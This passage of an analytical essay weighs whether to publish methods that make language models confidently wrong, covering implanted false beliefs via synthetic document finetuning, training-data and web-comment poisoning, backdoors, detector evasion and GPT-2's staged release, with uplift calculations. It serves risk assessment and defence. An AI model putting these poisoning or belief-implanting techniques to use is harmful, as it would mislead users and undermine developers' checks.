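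The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so the published cases probably make operators look more inventive than most of them are. A company that caught someone implanting a false belief in a model would also have a strong reason to publish the case. The lack of such cases is therefore some evidence that this isn't happening among the activity the companies can see.

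Anthropic's use of the word "uplift" can mislead here, because it refers to the harm an operator does with AI compared with the harm they would do without it, in speed, scale and depth. An operation could show a large uplift in this sense even if a method for making models wrong would have given it no marginal uplift.

An invented example shows how little the absence of cases should change someone's mind. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that at least one influence operation is using a model with an implanted falsehood. If one is, the companies will miss it or say nothing about it nine times in ten. When the reviewer reads their reports and finds no such case, the probability becomes

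(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18

which is hardly lower than before. If the companies would miss only half of such operations, it would fall to about 11 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but it is probably low for models that operators run privately.

Detection also depends on how the operator uses the model. A propaganda article (route 1) carries little trace of the model that wrote it, so an altered model could stay hidden for years. A chatbot that misinforms its users (route 2) has to be open to the public to do any harm, so journalists and researchers can question it without an AI company's help. But a chatbot that was wrong about only one subject, such as a particular airliner, could pass many tests before anyone asked about it.

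## Estimating what the published method adds

Operators can hide a privately run model, so a reviewer can't wait for a confirmed case of misuse before judging a paper. The reviewer has to estimate the marginal uplift by comparing what the method lets attackers do with what they can do without it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating how much risk a release adds. The steps were written for open-weight models, but they also work for a published method. The analyst names the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without the new release and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that the release adds risk beyond this baseline, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

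Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions in two worked examples. They judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. For faked sexual images, they found considerable added risk. People could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the fine-tuned model, others could use it with no expertise.

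Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete, including the one on disinformation. That study, Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), estimated how much money language models save propagandists on writing. Kapoor and colleagues objected that it didn't examine whether the text works or what it costs to distribute, and they thought distribution probably costs more than writing.

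The table applies the steps to the three routes, with a published method in place of the open model.

| Step | Writing propaganda (route 1) | Misleading chatbot (route 2) | Other people's models (route 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | An operator wants many texts that make one claim | An operator wants a chatbot that users trust and that keeps to one falsehood | An outsider wants a falsehood in a chatbot that somebody else runs |
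| Existing risk | High, since many models write such text when told to | Moderate, since instructions can turn a chatbot but users may talk it out of the claim | Low for most subjects, higher for obscure ones |
| Existing defences | Refusals, account removal, editors' checks | Refusals and monitoring on hosted models, almost none on private ones | Data filters, later training, checks on where a model came from |
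| Evidence of added risk | None, and scattered errors would probably make the text worse | Some, for plausible claims under questioning | Little for training data or web search, some for altered copies |
| Ease of defence | Unchanged, because platforms can act on accounts whatever model wrote the text | Hard, because testers must guess the subject | Fairly easy for exact copies, hard for "improved" versions |
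| Main uncertainty | Whether private models will need new methods if refusals improve | How many users push back, and how well a good instruction would hold | Whether varied documents still work when they are a tiny share of the training text |

Existing defences against fake accounts are weak. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation*, researchers bought fake engagement from commercial services and found that most platforms struggled to remove the accounts behind it. X did comparatively well, removing half of the identified fake accounts. Weak defences raise the risk from all propaganda, but not the share of that risk that comes from a new way to make models wrong.

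Estimating harm takes more than a good estimate of uplift. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers don't yet understand well what determines how far manipulative AI content spreads or how much damage it does.

### A limit on what cheaper text can save

For written propaganda, the campaign's budget limits the uplift from cheaper text. Suppose a campaign costs $100,000, of which $5,000 pays for text and the rest for staff, accounts and distribution. Both figures are assumptions. If a method made the text free, then

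largest possible saving = text cost / total cost = 5,000 / 100,000 = 5 per cent

The operator could spend the saving on making the campaign about 5 per cent bigger. A real method would save less, because text would still cost something to produce.

The result depends heavily on the share that goes on text, which Musser's model helps to estimate. He assumes that a model drafts posts and a person checks them, so that

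cost per usable post = (w / (αL) + IC) / p

where w is the worker's hourly wage, L is the number of posts the worker could write in an hour, α is how many times faster checking is than writing, IC is the cost of running the model for one post, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Press reports on Russian propaganda firms gave him wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post written by a person then costs 44 cents on average. With checking two to ten times faster than writing and three quarters of the drafts usable, his ranges give about 13 cents.

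The next table uses these costs for an invented campaign of 100,000 posts with $95,000 of other expenses.

| How the operator gets posts | Cost per post | Cost of text | Most that free text could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write them | $0.44 | $44,000 | 32% |
| A model drafts and people check | about $0.13 | about $13,000 | 12% |
| A model writes and nobody checks | $0.0024 | $240 | 0.3% |

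Using an ordinary model cuts the cost from $44,000 to $13,000. About nine tenths of the remaining 13 cents pays people to check the drafts, and a method for making a model confidently wrong doesn't remove that work.

Such a method would affect the cost mainly through p, the share of drafts that are usable. If nine in ten drafts are already usable, a perfect method could cut the cost of text by at most 10 per cent, or $500 in the $100,000 campaign. A weak copy that garbles names and dates would probably lower p. If only six in ten of its drafts were usable, the text would cost 50 per cent more.

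Musser's figures are from 2023, when OpenAI charged up to $0.0024 for a 40-token post. Newer evidence suggests the price is now lower. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a competition in which 108 teams of Australian students built bots to sway a simulated election and published 7,068,206 posts. daily.dev's *Wargame exercise shows how social media manipulation works* puts each team's budget at AU$0 to AU$100. If that is right, a post cost at most about 0.15 Australian cents on average.

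Fake accounts are cheap in some countries too. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, vendors charged an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan for the text-message verification that a fake account needs. At those prices, verifying 1,000 accounts would cost about $260 in the United States and $4,930 in Japan.

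A reviewer should look at the saving in dollars as well as the percentage, because text can be a large share of a small budget. At these prices, a spammer who verified 1,000 American accounts for $260 and published 100,000 unchecked posts for $240 would spend 48 per cent of the budget on text. Free text would nearly halve the cost of the campaign, but it would save only $240.

Verification is also only part of what accounts cost. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's verifications worked 21 per cent of the time and another's worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Operators also have to replace banned accounts and find real people to read the posts. Musser thinks maintaining accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

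### When the model is the product

The cost limit doesn't apply to a chatbot that misinforms its users. Its operator doesn't pay for text by the post, and a method could be valuable without saving money if it made the chatbot state the falsehood more reliably or made the falsehood harder to discover.

Reliability has a limit of its own. Suppose a chatbot with an implanted claim and one with the claim in its instructions both state the falsehood when a user first asks. They differ only when the user objects, so

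extra conversations in which the falsehood survives = q × (h_method − h_baseline)

where q is the share of users who object and h is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot keeps to the claim. In the tests by Sutradhar and Roger, h was 47 per cent for the model they had trained to accept claims from its prompt and 0.6 per cent for the untrained one. If 5 per cent of users object (an assumption), the method gains about 2.3 conversations in every hundred. If half of them object, it gains 23.

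The untrained model had no instruction to defend the claim, so these figures probably overstate the gain. If a well-written instruction raised its score to 30 per cent and 5 per cent of users objected, the gain would be less than one conversation in a hundred. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such an instruction or how often users object, though doing so would take little effort.

Concealment matters most when the operator releases the model's weights, because instructions given in a prompt aren't included in them. In that case, the attacker's best alternatives are knowledge editing, public since 2022, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF), public since 2025. A new method should be compared with SDF, the stronger of the two. It adds to what an attacker can already do only if the claims it implants last longer, take less effort to implant or evade more checks.

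### Who gains, and from which part of the release

A state with its own engineers could repeat most fine-tuning work from a short description, and might well have thought of the method anyway, so the paper saves it some time. Musser found little reason for states to build a propaganda model from scratch. In his comparison, training a model for $4.6 million instead of fine-tuning an existing open one for $600 paid off only after about 410 million posts.

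Established operators don't seem short of methods, either. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* covers several well-known campaigns, including CopyCop, and found that AI had made them faster and larger while the quality of their content stayed low. The operators could have gotten better text from ordinary models but evidently didn't try.

Propagandists may respond more to convenience than to capability. Musser sees signs of this in Russian operations, where faked images and videos remained a minor part long after the technology existed, and in disinformation generally, where AI images became common only when simple image generators appeared.

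Novices depend even more on convenience. Three quarters of the students whom Vassar and colleagues surveyed had never used a social media platform's official programming interface. After the competition, half agreed that building a bot had been easy, and those with no Python experience found it hardest. The organisers had given the teams a Python template, and someone who struggles with that would get little use from a paper that explains a training procedure.

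The parts of a release therefore help different people. The idea alone, such as the finding that varied documents implant a claim better than repeated ones, helps someone who can already build the rest. Working code helps a small firm with one or two engineers, who could run a training job but might need weeks to write and debug the code. Groups like this probably gain the most from published code, since a state can write its own and a novice can't run it.

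Trained weights help anyone who can download and run a model, which is why Kapoor and colleagues worried about shared image models. Once released, the weights can't be withdrawn, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also notes. But a novice would gain much more from a prompt-conditioned model, which accepts any claim typed into it, than from a model trained on a single falsehood.

### Objections to counting only what is added

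Some critics reject marginal reasoning altogether. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS*, which is about AI that could kill millions of people, compares such reasoning to running a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, then excusing this because another laboratory is just as careless. That excuse is bad because it gets the marginal risk wrong. With one such laboratory the monthly chance of a pandemic is 1 per cent, and with two it is 1.99 per cent. The second adds almost as much risk as the first, so correct marginal reasoning would also rule it out.

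A better argument in the post is that small increases in risk accumulate. If ten companies each add 1 per cent to a risk every month, the total grows by about 10 per cent a month, although no single company adds much. The risk added by individual papers could accumulate in the same way.

For written propaganda, no number of papers that make text cheaper can together save an operator more than it spends on text, which is $5,000 in the first example. The combined effect of papers on chatbots has no such limit. One paper might make a chatbot maintain an implanted claim when questioned, another might remove the need to retrain for each claim, and another might hide the claim from inspectors. A reviewer should therefore consider what the new paper makes possible in combination with those already published.

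Sometimes each contribution is small because the harm would happen anyway. A commenter on the post imagined developers who each have an 80 per cent chance of building a dangerous AI system, with a 90 per cent chance that the first one built is fatal. Two developers give an 86.4 per cent chance of disaster and three give 89.3 per cent, so the third adds less than three points. The post's author accepted that the original arithmetic had been too simple. Similarly, removing one open model that writes propaganda changes little while the others remain. Marginal reasoning gives the right answer about that one model, but it doesn't settle whether developers should have agreed to hold all of them back.

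The baseline for comparison also shifts, because each release adds to what attackers already have and makes the next one look harmless. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this a "boiling frog" effect, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in absolute risk.

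Reviewers can deal with much of this by giving two figures. One compares the method with the best alternative available today, and the other with the best available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2022. The current comparison is the right one for deciding about a single paper, because withholding the paper won't undo what has already been published. The fixed comparison shows whether the whole line of research is becoming dangerous, which is a question for the laboratories, funders and conferences that can influence many papers at once.

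Williams, Dreksler and colleagues warn that companies can overestimate a competitor's model and relax their own precautions without good reason. A researcher could similarly assume that an older method is "already out there" when its code no longer runs or its effect was weak. Researchers should test the older method before citing it as a reason to relax precautions.

Averages can also hide rare, severe cases. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) examined 135 items that Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign, posted on X in the first three months of 2025. Nearly all got little attention from real users. But one video, which falsely claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, received more than 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it.

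Cheaper text would have made such a success only slightly more likely. If each item independently has a 1 in 135 chance of breaking out, which is a guess from a single case, a campaign of 135 items has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. An operator who spent a 5 per cent saving on more items could produce 142, which would raise the chance to 65 per cent.

This reply covers how often a falsehood spreads widely, but not how much damage it does. One false report during an epidemic or a disputed vote count could do more harm than a thousand ordinary posts. The reviewer should work out the worst plausible use separately and ask whether the method makes that use more likely, even if the method's average effect is close to zero.

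### A trial that would measure the uplift

Biologists have tested uplift directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, three of which represented the main steps of making a virus.

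The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent finished the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, which had no models. That difference could easily be chance. The models may still have helped a little. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated their success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

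A disinformation trial could copy this design with a different comparison. Every participant would get a current open-weight model, a computer to run it on, and permission to instruct it however they liked. One group would get nothing more, while each of the others would also get either the paper, the paper with its code, or the finished weights, so the researchers could measure the uplift from each part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a three-group study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which compared an unreleased model with existing public tools. The study's organisers tried to balance the groups by participants' earlier experience with language models, which would matter here too.

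Each participant would have a week to build a chatbot that gives a harmless false answer, such as the wrong oven temperature for a cake. Paid testers would then question the chatbots, some casually and some persistently, without knowing which group had built each one. No false claim would need to reach the public. The main outcome would be the share of chatbots that still gave the false answer at the end. The researchers would also record the hours and money each participant spent, and whether an inspector could find the falsehood.

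The biology trial shows how easily such a study can end up too small. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish the main tasks, and because far fewer did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the chatbot trial, suppose half of the participants succeed without the method and 70 per cent succeed with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need

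n ≈ 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90 people in each group

where 7.85 is the standard multiplier for that chance of detection and a 5 per cent significance level. If the true rates were 10 and 20 per cent, they would need about 200. A pilot study would help, and so would recording how many objections each chatbot survives, because that captures partial success.

The researchers should decide beforehand how much uplift would change the decision to publish, then check whether the trial rules out that much, because a result of "no significant difference" wouldn't prove that the method is harmless. Hong and colleagues, for example, were able to conclude that an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times was unlikely, which is more useful than reporting only that there was no significant difference. The researchers should also recruit some experienced engineers, since we can't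 infer much from novices about what a professional firm or a state could do.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind for disinformation. Akbulut and colleagues measured how manipulative chatbots affect their audience, not how much a method helps the person who builds one. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), participants who played "Disinformers" used a chatbot to write false content and plan their strategy, but the study describes how they used it rather than how much it helped. *IO Factory* (2026) is closer in form because it compares matched simulations with and without a campaign, each with 10,000 simulated citizens. However, its 1,000 operators are also simulated, and the comparison measures the effect of the whole campaign rather than one method.

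The student competition is the closest thing to an uplift trial with human operators. The bots produced about 60 per cent of the platform's content and, according to UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025), swung the result by almost two percentage points. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens run by language models, so the swing may not carry over to people. Every team also used AI, so the result can't show what AI added, let alone what a particular method added. The organisers could turn a future round into an uplift trial by giving a randomly chosen half of the teams a published method and the other half only ordinary models.

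## Choosing what to publish and what to hold back

Marginal uplift covers only the harm a paper might do. Withholding a method from propagandists also withholds it from people who might use it to make models more accurate, test lie detectors or keep poisoned text out of training data.

### What defenders gain

Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD) makes a model more accurate by subtracting the predictions of a deliberately inaccurate version, which somebody has to build first. The inaccurate version can be much smaller than the model it corrects. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues used one with 7 billion weights to correct the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the larger model's score on the strictest TruthfulQA measure rose from 37.7 to 51.0 per cent, a bigger gain than for either of the smaller Llama 2 chat models. ICD also increased the time to produce an answer by about 1.6 times.

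Other researchers look for the parts of a model that make it guess. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. In each model they found a set of components, typically about 5 per cent of the total, that pushed it towards answering or declining to answer. A simple classifier that used these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves at deciding when to answer, and it wrongly declined 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 32.0 per cent for the models.

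The same discovery can also be used to make a model guess more often. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the components that favour answering, the rate of unsupported answers rose from 29.6 to 41.8 per cent. An attacker could copy this but could not control the content of the extra guesses.

Researchers can also use deliberately flawed models to check whether a safety test works. Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors did well on models prompted to lie but poorly on models trained to lie, a weakness nobody could have discovered without training models to lie.

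Some promised benefits have not yet been demonstrated. Sutradhar and Roger developed prompt-conditioned synthetic document finetuning (SDF) mainly for safety audits, but in their first audit experiments it did not clearly work better than putting the claim in an ordinary system prompt. They suspect this is because the small models they used already behaved as if they believed what the prompt told them. A reviewer should therefore treat this benefit as a possibility, as they would an untested harm.

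Research on data poisoning mostly serves as a warning. Anthropic argues that the 250-document result shows the need for defences that work even when the number of poisoned documents stays small as the training set grows.

### When publication helps defence more than attack

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for weighing how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on how many would get the knowledge anyway and how many have the skill to use it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether publication brings more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

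Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers' ideas about publication come from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence because the company can write a patch and send it to every affected computer. They argue that nobody can assume the same of AI research. A convincing false story, for example, exploits what people believe, which no company can fix with a software update.

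When deciding what to publish about a method for making language models confidently wrong, it helps to ask whether defenders can act on the finding and whether attackers could have found it on their own.

Publishing poisoning research gives defenders useful information and gives attackers little. Graf and colleagues, who studied how attackers could use web comments to get text into training data, suggest several defenses. Developers can strip comments from pages or filter them separately, treat pages that accept anonymous posts as riskier, and compare successive copies of a page to find newly added text. Site owners can require people to log in. An attacker probably wouldn't have discovered alone how many documents a backdoor needs, but knowing the number is little help without a way to get them into the training data.

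SDF is a harder case because, although auditors can learn to look for implanted beliefs, nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Someone experienced in training models might well have thought of writing many documents about a false claim, but the detailed findings, such as how much document variety matters, would have taken longer to discover. Publication therefore mostly helps people who are skilled enough to follow the paper but would not have done the research themselves.

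An attacker could learn little from ICD's weak copy, because training a model on false statements is the obvious way to make it state falsehoods.

Defenders sometimes need access to the dangerous model itself. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that it was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92 per cent accuracy compared with 73 per cent for the best alternative. That was a good argument for releasing Grover to people who build detectors, but a weaker one for releasing it to everybody, because an attacker could use another model whose articles Grover recognised less well.

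### What the papers state and what they release

A paper's dual-use statement discusses how people might misuse the work. In recent papers, these statements have little connection with how much the researchers released.

| Paper | What it states about misuse | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | The work may "inadvertently provide hints" about making models fabricate | Code, data and model, by the paper's account |
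| Anthropic, on the 250-document study | Poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" | A description of how to build the poisoned documents |
| Graf and colleagues | Live tests could harm users or systems, so the tests were simulated | Code, example texts and a list of defences |
| Tian and Rizoiu | The aim is not "a recipe for poisoning" | Code for building the training text, plus every answer and its label |
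| Sutradhar and Roger | The method is a research tool, not something for deployed models | Full training settings and a description of how they made the documents |
| Chakrabarti | Others could invert the risk signal to evade detectors | The formulas behind the signal |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Nothing in the main text | Code |

The ICD paper does include such a statement, and it openly acknowledges the risk. It says the main aim is to make models more factual, but doesn't explain why that required releasing the weak model. The published version gives a placeholder address for the data, code and model, although its first page links to a code repository. A reviewer should check that a promised release exists before counting it as a benefit or a risk.

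Anthropic's argument is more substantial. It is that an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model, so the developer can look for the kind of document the research describes. This holds only if the developer does look, and a developer who finds the poison after training may have to retrain the model from scratch. Anthropic also acknowledges that publication might encourage attackers. The researchers reduced that risk by choosing a low-stakes behaviour, producing gibberish.

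Graf and colleagues limited the risk from their experiment by posting test comments only on local copies of WordPress, the software behind about 85 per cent of the pages with comments. This protected the public during the research, but it doesn't stop a reader from using the code afterwards, so what to release is a separate decision.

Tian and Rizoiu's statement that their release isn't a recipe is hard to reconcile with their supplementary material, which includes code that builds a corpus of false statements. That is a recipe in the ordinary sense. The release is probably harmless because the recipe is so simple that any programmer could write the code for the capitals experiment in an hour. It would have been better for the statement to give this reason than to deny that the release was a recipe.

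Chakrabarti's paper concerns passages where a model seems confident but is likely to be wrong. One common detector samples several answers and checks how much their meanings differ. It scored false claims about 30 per cent lower when they followed another false claim than when they were the first in a run. An attacker might therefore try to push a model into errors that the detector tends to miss.

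Few propagandists would need to evade this detector. Someone who runs a dishonest chatbot can leave it out, and an outsider who plants web pages has no control over how the model generates its text. Chakrabarti offers two weaker reassurances. Chakrabarti notes that the signal requires access to the model's internal probabilities, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. Chakrabarti also asserts, without measuring it, that publication helps detection at least as much as evasion.

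Sutradhar and Roger's single sentence describes how they see their method, which gives a reviewer little idea of what other people could do with it. A more useful statement, four or five sentences long, would name the likely attacker, compare the method with that attacker's best alternative and explain the release. They could write that a small team with some training experience could use the method to build a chatbot that accepts typed-in falsehoods, and that nobody had compared it with a model told to defend the claim. They could then explain what the training settings add for researchers who want to repeat the work.

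### What happened with GPT-2

The best-known attempt to hold back a language model began in February 2019, when OpenAI described GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the full version to produce deceptive text. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases let the company analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

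OpenAI also shared the model with outside partners. Researchers at one of them, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The scores were 6.07 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model with 1.5 billion. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Reviewers likewise need to consider how much risk a publication adds to what is already public. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. This showed that misuse was possible, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that it was happening.

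OpenAI also released a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, while accepting that attackers could use it to practise evading detection. It didn't consider the detector good enough to use alone, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose one post in a hundred comes from GPT-2 and the detector also wrongly flags 5 per cent of human posts, which is an assumption. The chance that a flagged post really came from GPT-2 is then

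(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

so about five flags in six would be false alarms.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. CSET reports that several groups reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during those months, and that one independent researcher announced he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI but later decided against it. By November, other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI finished the staged release anyway, to give the research community a complete example of the process.

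Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released Grover in stages.

Researchers could release a method in stages by publishing the finding, giving defenders a few months, and then releasing the code unless something had changed. They would have to decide in advance what would stop the code release, or the stages would only delay it. OpenAI did this loosely in August 2019, when it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the GPT-2 version it had just released might change its plan for the largest version.

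### What conferences and voluntary norms ask for

GPT-2 prompted a wider discussion of publication norms. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, that laboratories review those harms early in a project, and that conferences consider them in peer review. The advice is voluntary. Early review is the most useful part, because a team that considers misuse before the experiment can choose a harmless falsehood to implant, instead of only deciding what to leave out of a finished paper.

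Conferences have more power because they can reject a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring statements on broader impact in 2020 and later moved to a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors state whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. They can answer "no" if they give a reason, and reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. Authors also state whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, so the checklist encourages researchers with a risky method both to share their materials and to safeguard them.

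The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, has authors state on a checklist whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. Organisers can reject a paper without review if the answers are missing or misleading. These rules mainly enforce disclosure. The ICD paper appeared at an ACL conference in 2025, and its researchers answered the question about risks with a paragraph on misuse. The question didn't require them to withhold anything.

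*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards for what AI systems say, with institutions to test the systems before and after release. The basic standard is that an AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that it should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Applying this standard doesn't require deciding whether a model is lying. A chatbot with an implanted belief would violate it, as would one told to deceive, because a competent system would have detected that the statement was likely to be false. But the proposal applies to systems that talk to the public, so a paper that explains how to build a bad system wouldn't violate it, and test models kept in a laboratory presumably wouldn't either.

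### Rules for developers

AI companies' safety frameworks treat persuasion differently. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to measures such as usage policies and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could use to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations.

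The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories agree to assess for their most capable models. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and this ban could apply to an operator whose chatbot misinforms its users.

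None of these rules covers what a researcher should put in a paper. The companies' frameworks cover their own models, and the EU code covers models far larger than those in most of this research. The AI Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and SDF uses a tiny fraction of that.

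Released weights are less clearly outside the law. Someone who downloads a research model and offers it to the public can't rely on the research exemption. But the researcher who uploaded it no longer controls the copies, so the law may deter people from offering a misleading service without protecting anyone from the release itself. When a university team has a small altered model, the team, its institution and the conference still decide in practice whether to release it.

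### From full release to withholding

**Full release.** Publishing the paper, code, data and weights gives other researchers the best chance of finding mistakes and lets people who build detectors start work immediately. A full release can't be undone, but it is reasonable when the method produces only scattered errors or attackers already have an equally good alternative.

Researchers should first check whether a less useful model would serve the same purpose. Results from Zhang, Cui and colleagues suggest that it often would.

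| What ICD subtracts from the Llama 2 7B chat model | TruthfulQA MC1 (%) | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.6 | none |
| The raw Llama 2 7B, without any false training | 41.8 | 48% |
| A copy with 1.3 billion weights, trained on falsehoods | 43.0 | 62% |
| A copy with 7 billion weights, trained on falsehoods | 46.3 | 100% |

Anyone can download the raw model, so a defender could get nearly half of the benefit without anyone making a new inaccurate model. The smallest copy provides more of that benefit and would presumably write less convincing propaganda than the larger one. A team could release the smallest copy and only describe the larger one.

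Publishing the code but withholding the false documents does little to stop a capable attacker, who can generate a set for one claim for about $80. Other researchers can do the same, but their documents will differ from the originals, and if their results differ too, they won't know why. Withholding the documents is more useful for keeping them off the open web, where developers might collect them for training or chatbots might find them in a search. A password-protected archive would mostly prevent this, even with the password printed beside it, because crawlers generally don't open such files.

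One option is to publish results without the means to repeat them. Tian and Rizoiu's supplementary material includes all the models' answers, the labels people gave them, and scripts that check the results without running a model. Other researchers can use it to judge whether the labels are fair and recalculate every percentage, but not to find a fault in the training. This is a good option when the answers themselves are harmless, and defenders lose very little by it. Even Tian and Rizoiu can't rebuild everything, because they didn't record the exact versions of the models they started from.

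A team can demonstrate a method with a harmless false claim, such as one about oven temperatures, instead of one about vaccines. The false documents and altered weights then do little damage if they spread. However, a harmless claim may be easier or harder to implant than a harmful one. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a harmless claim to which the original model assigns the same probability as the harmful one, since Slocum and colleagues found that this initial probability explained much of the variation in success.

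However, training on bad health advice can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, while training on an equally plausible false oven temperature may not. Harmless falsehoods also provide no protection once the code is published, because a user can replace them with harmful ones.

**Gated weights.** The researchers can keep an altered model off public sites and share it with people who apply, explain their purpose and agree not to pass it on. Established groups can then test their detectors on the real model, but students and researchers in poorer institutions may find it harder to get access. Leaks become more likely as the list grows. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

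1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 10 per cent for 10 recipients and 39 per cent for 50. Hosting the model and letting approved people send it questions would avoid most of that risk. Researchers who study a model's internal activations would then need the host to run their code.

**Advance notice.** Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The practice suits poisoning research, where a developer can add a filter before the next training run and a comment platform can change its default settings. It delays replication but doesn't otherwise hinder it. For SDF, notifying the developer often doesn't help, because the developer of an open-weight model can't update copies on other people's computers. Researchers could instead warn websites that host models and groups that audit them.

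A team might publish only the finding, reporting that a method works and how well but omitting the procedure. This keeps working code from the small firms most likely to benefit from it, although an expert may be able to reconstruct the method from the result. The loss to science is considerable, because even a detailed paper can leave doubts that only the code would settle, as DHI's printed formula did. If the procedure has to stay private, the team should ask an independent laboratory to repeat the work and publish whether it got the same result.

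Withholding everything would make sense if the method gave attackers a large advantage, defenders could do nothing about it and nobody else was close to finding it. The last condition is rarely true for long, as the attempts to copy GPT-2 showed. If a team stays silent, another may publish the whole method a few months later, before any defender has been warned. Telling the main developers privately would at least give them some warning.

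### A worked case: the altered medical chatbot

Suppose a university team trains an open-weight model as a health chatbot and uses SDF to implant a falsehood. The chatbot answers nearly every question well, but it confidently denies a dangerous interaction between two common medicines. Standard medical tests don't detect the falsehood, but the team's new audit usually does. The team now has to decide what to release.

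Modi, Menz and colleagues showed that an operator can already make a chatbot give false health advice by writing instructions, so the paper would add little for someone who wants to do that. The downloadable weights pose a greater risk, because another developer could build a product on them without noticing that the model gives false answers. Although the average uplift may be small, one wrong answer about a drug interaction could kill someone.

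| Item | Decision | Effect on other researchers |
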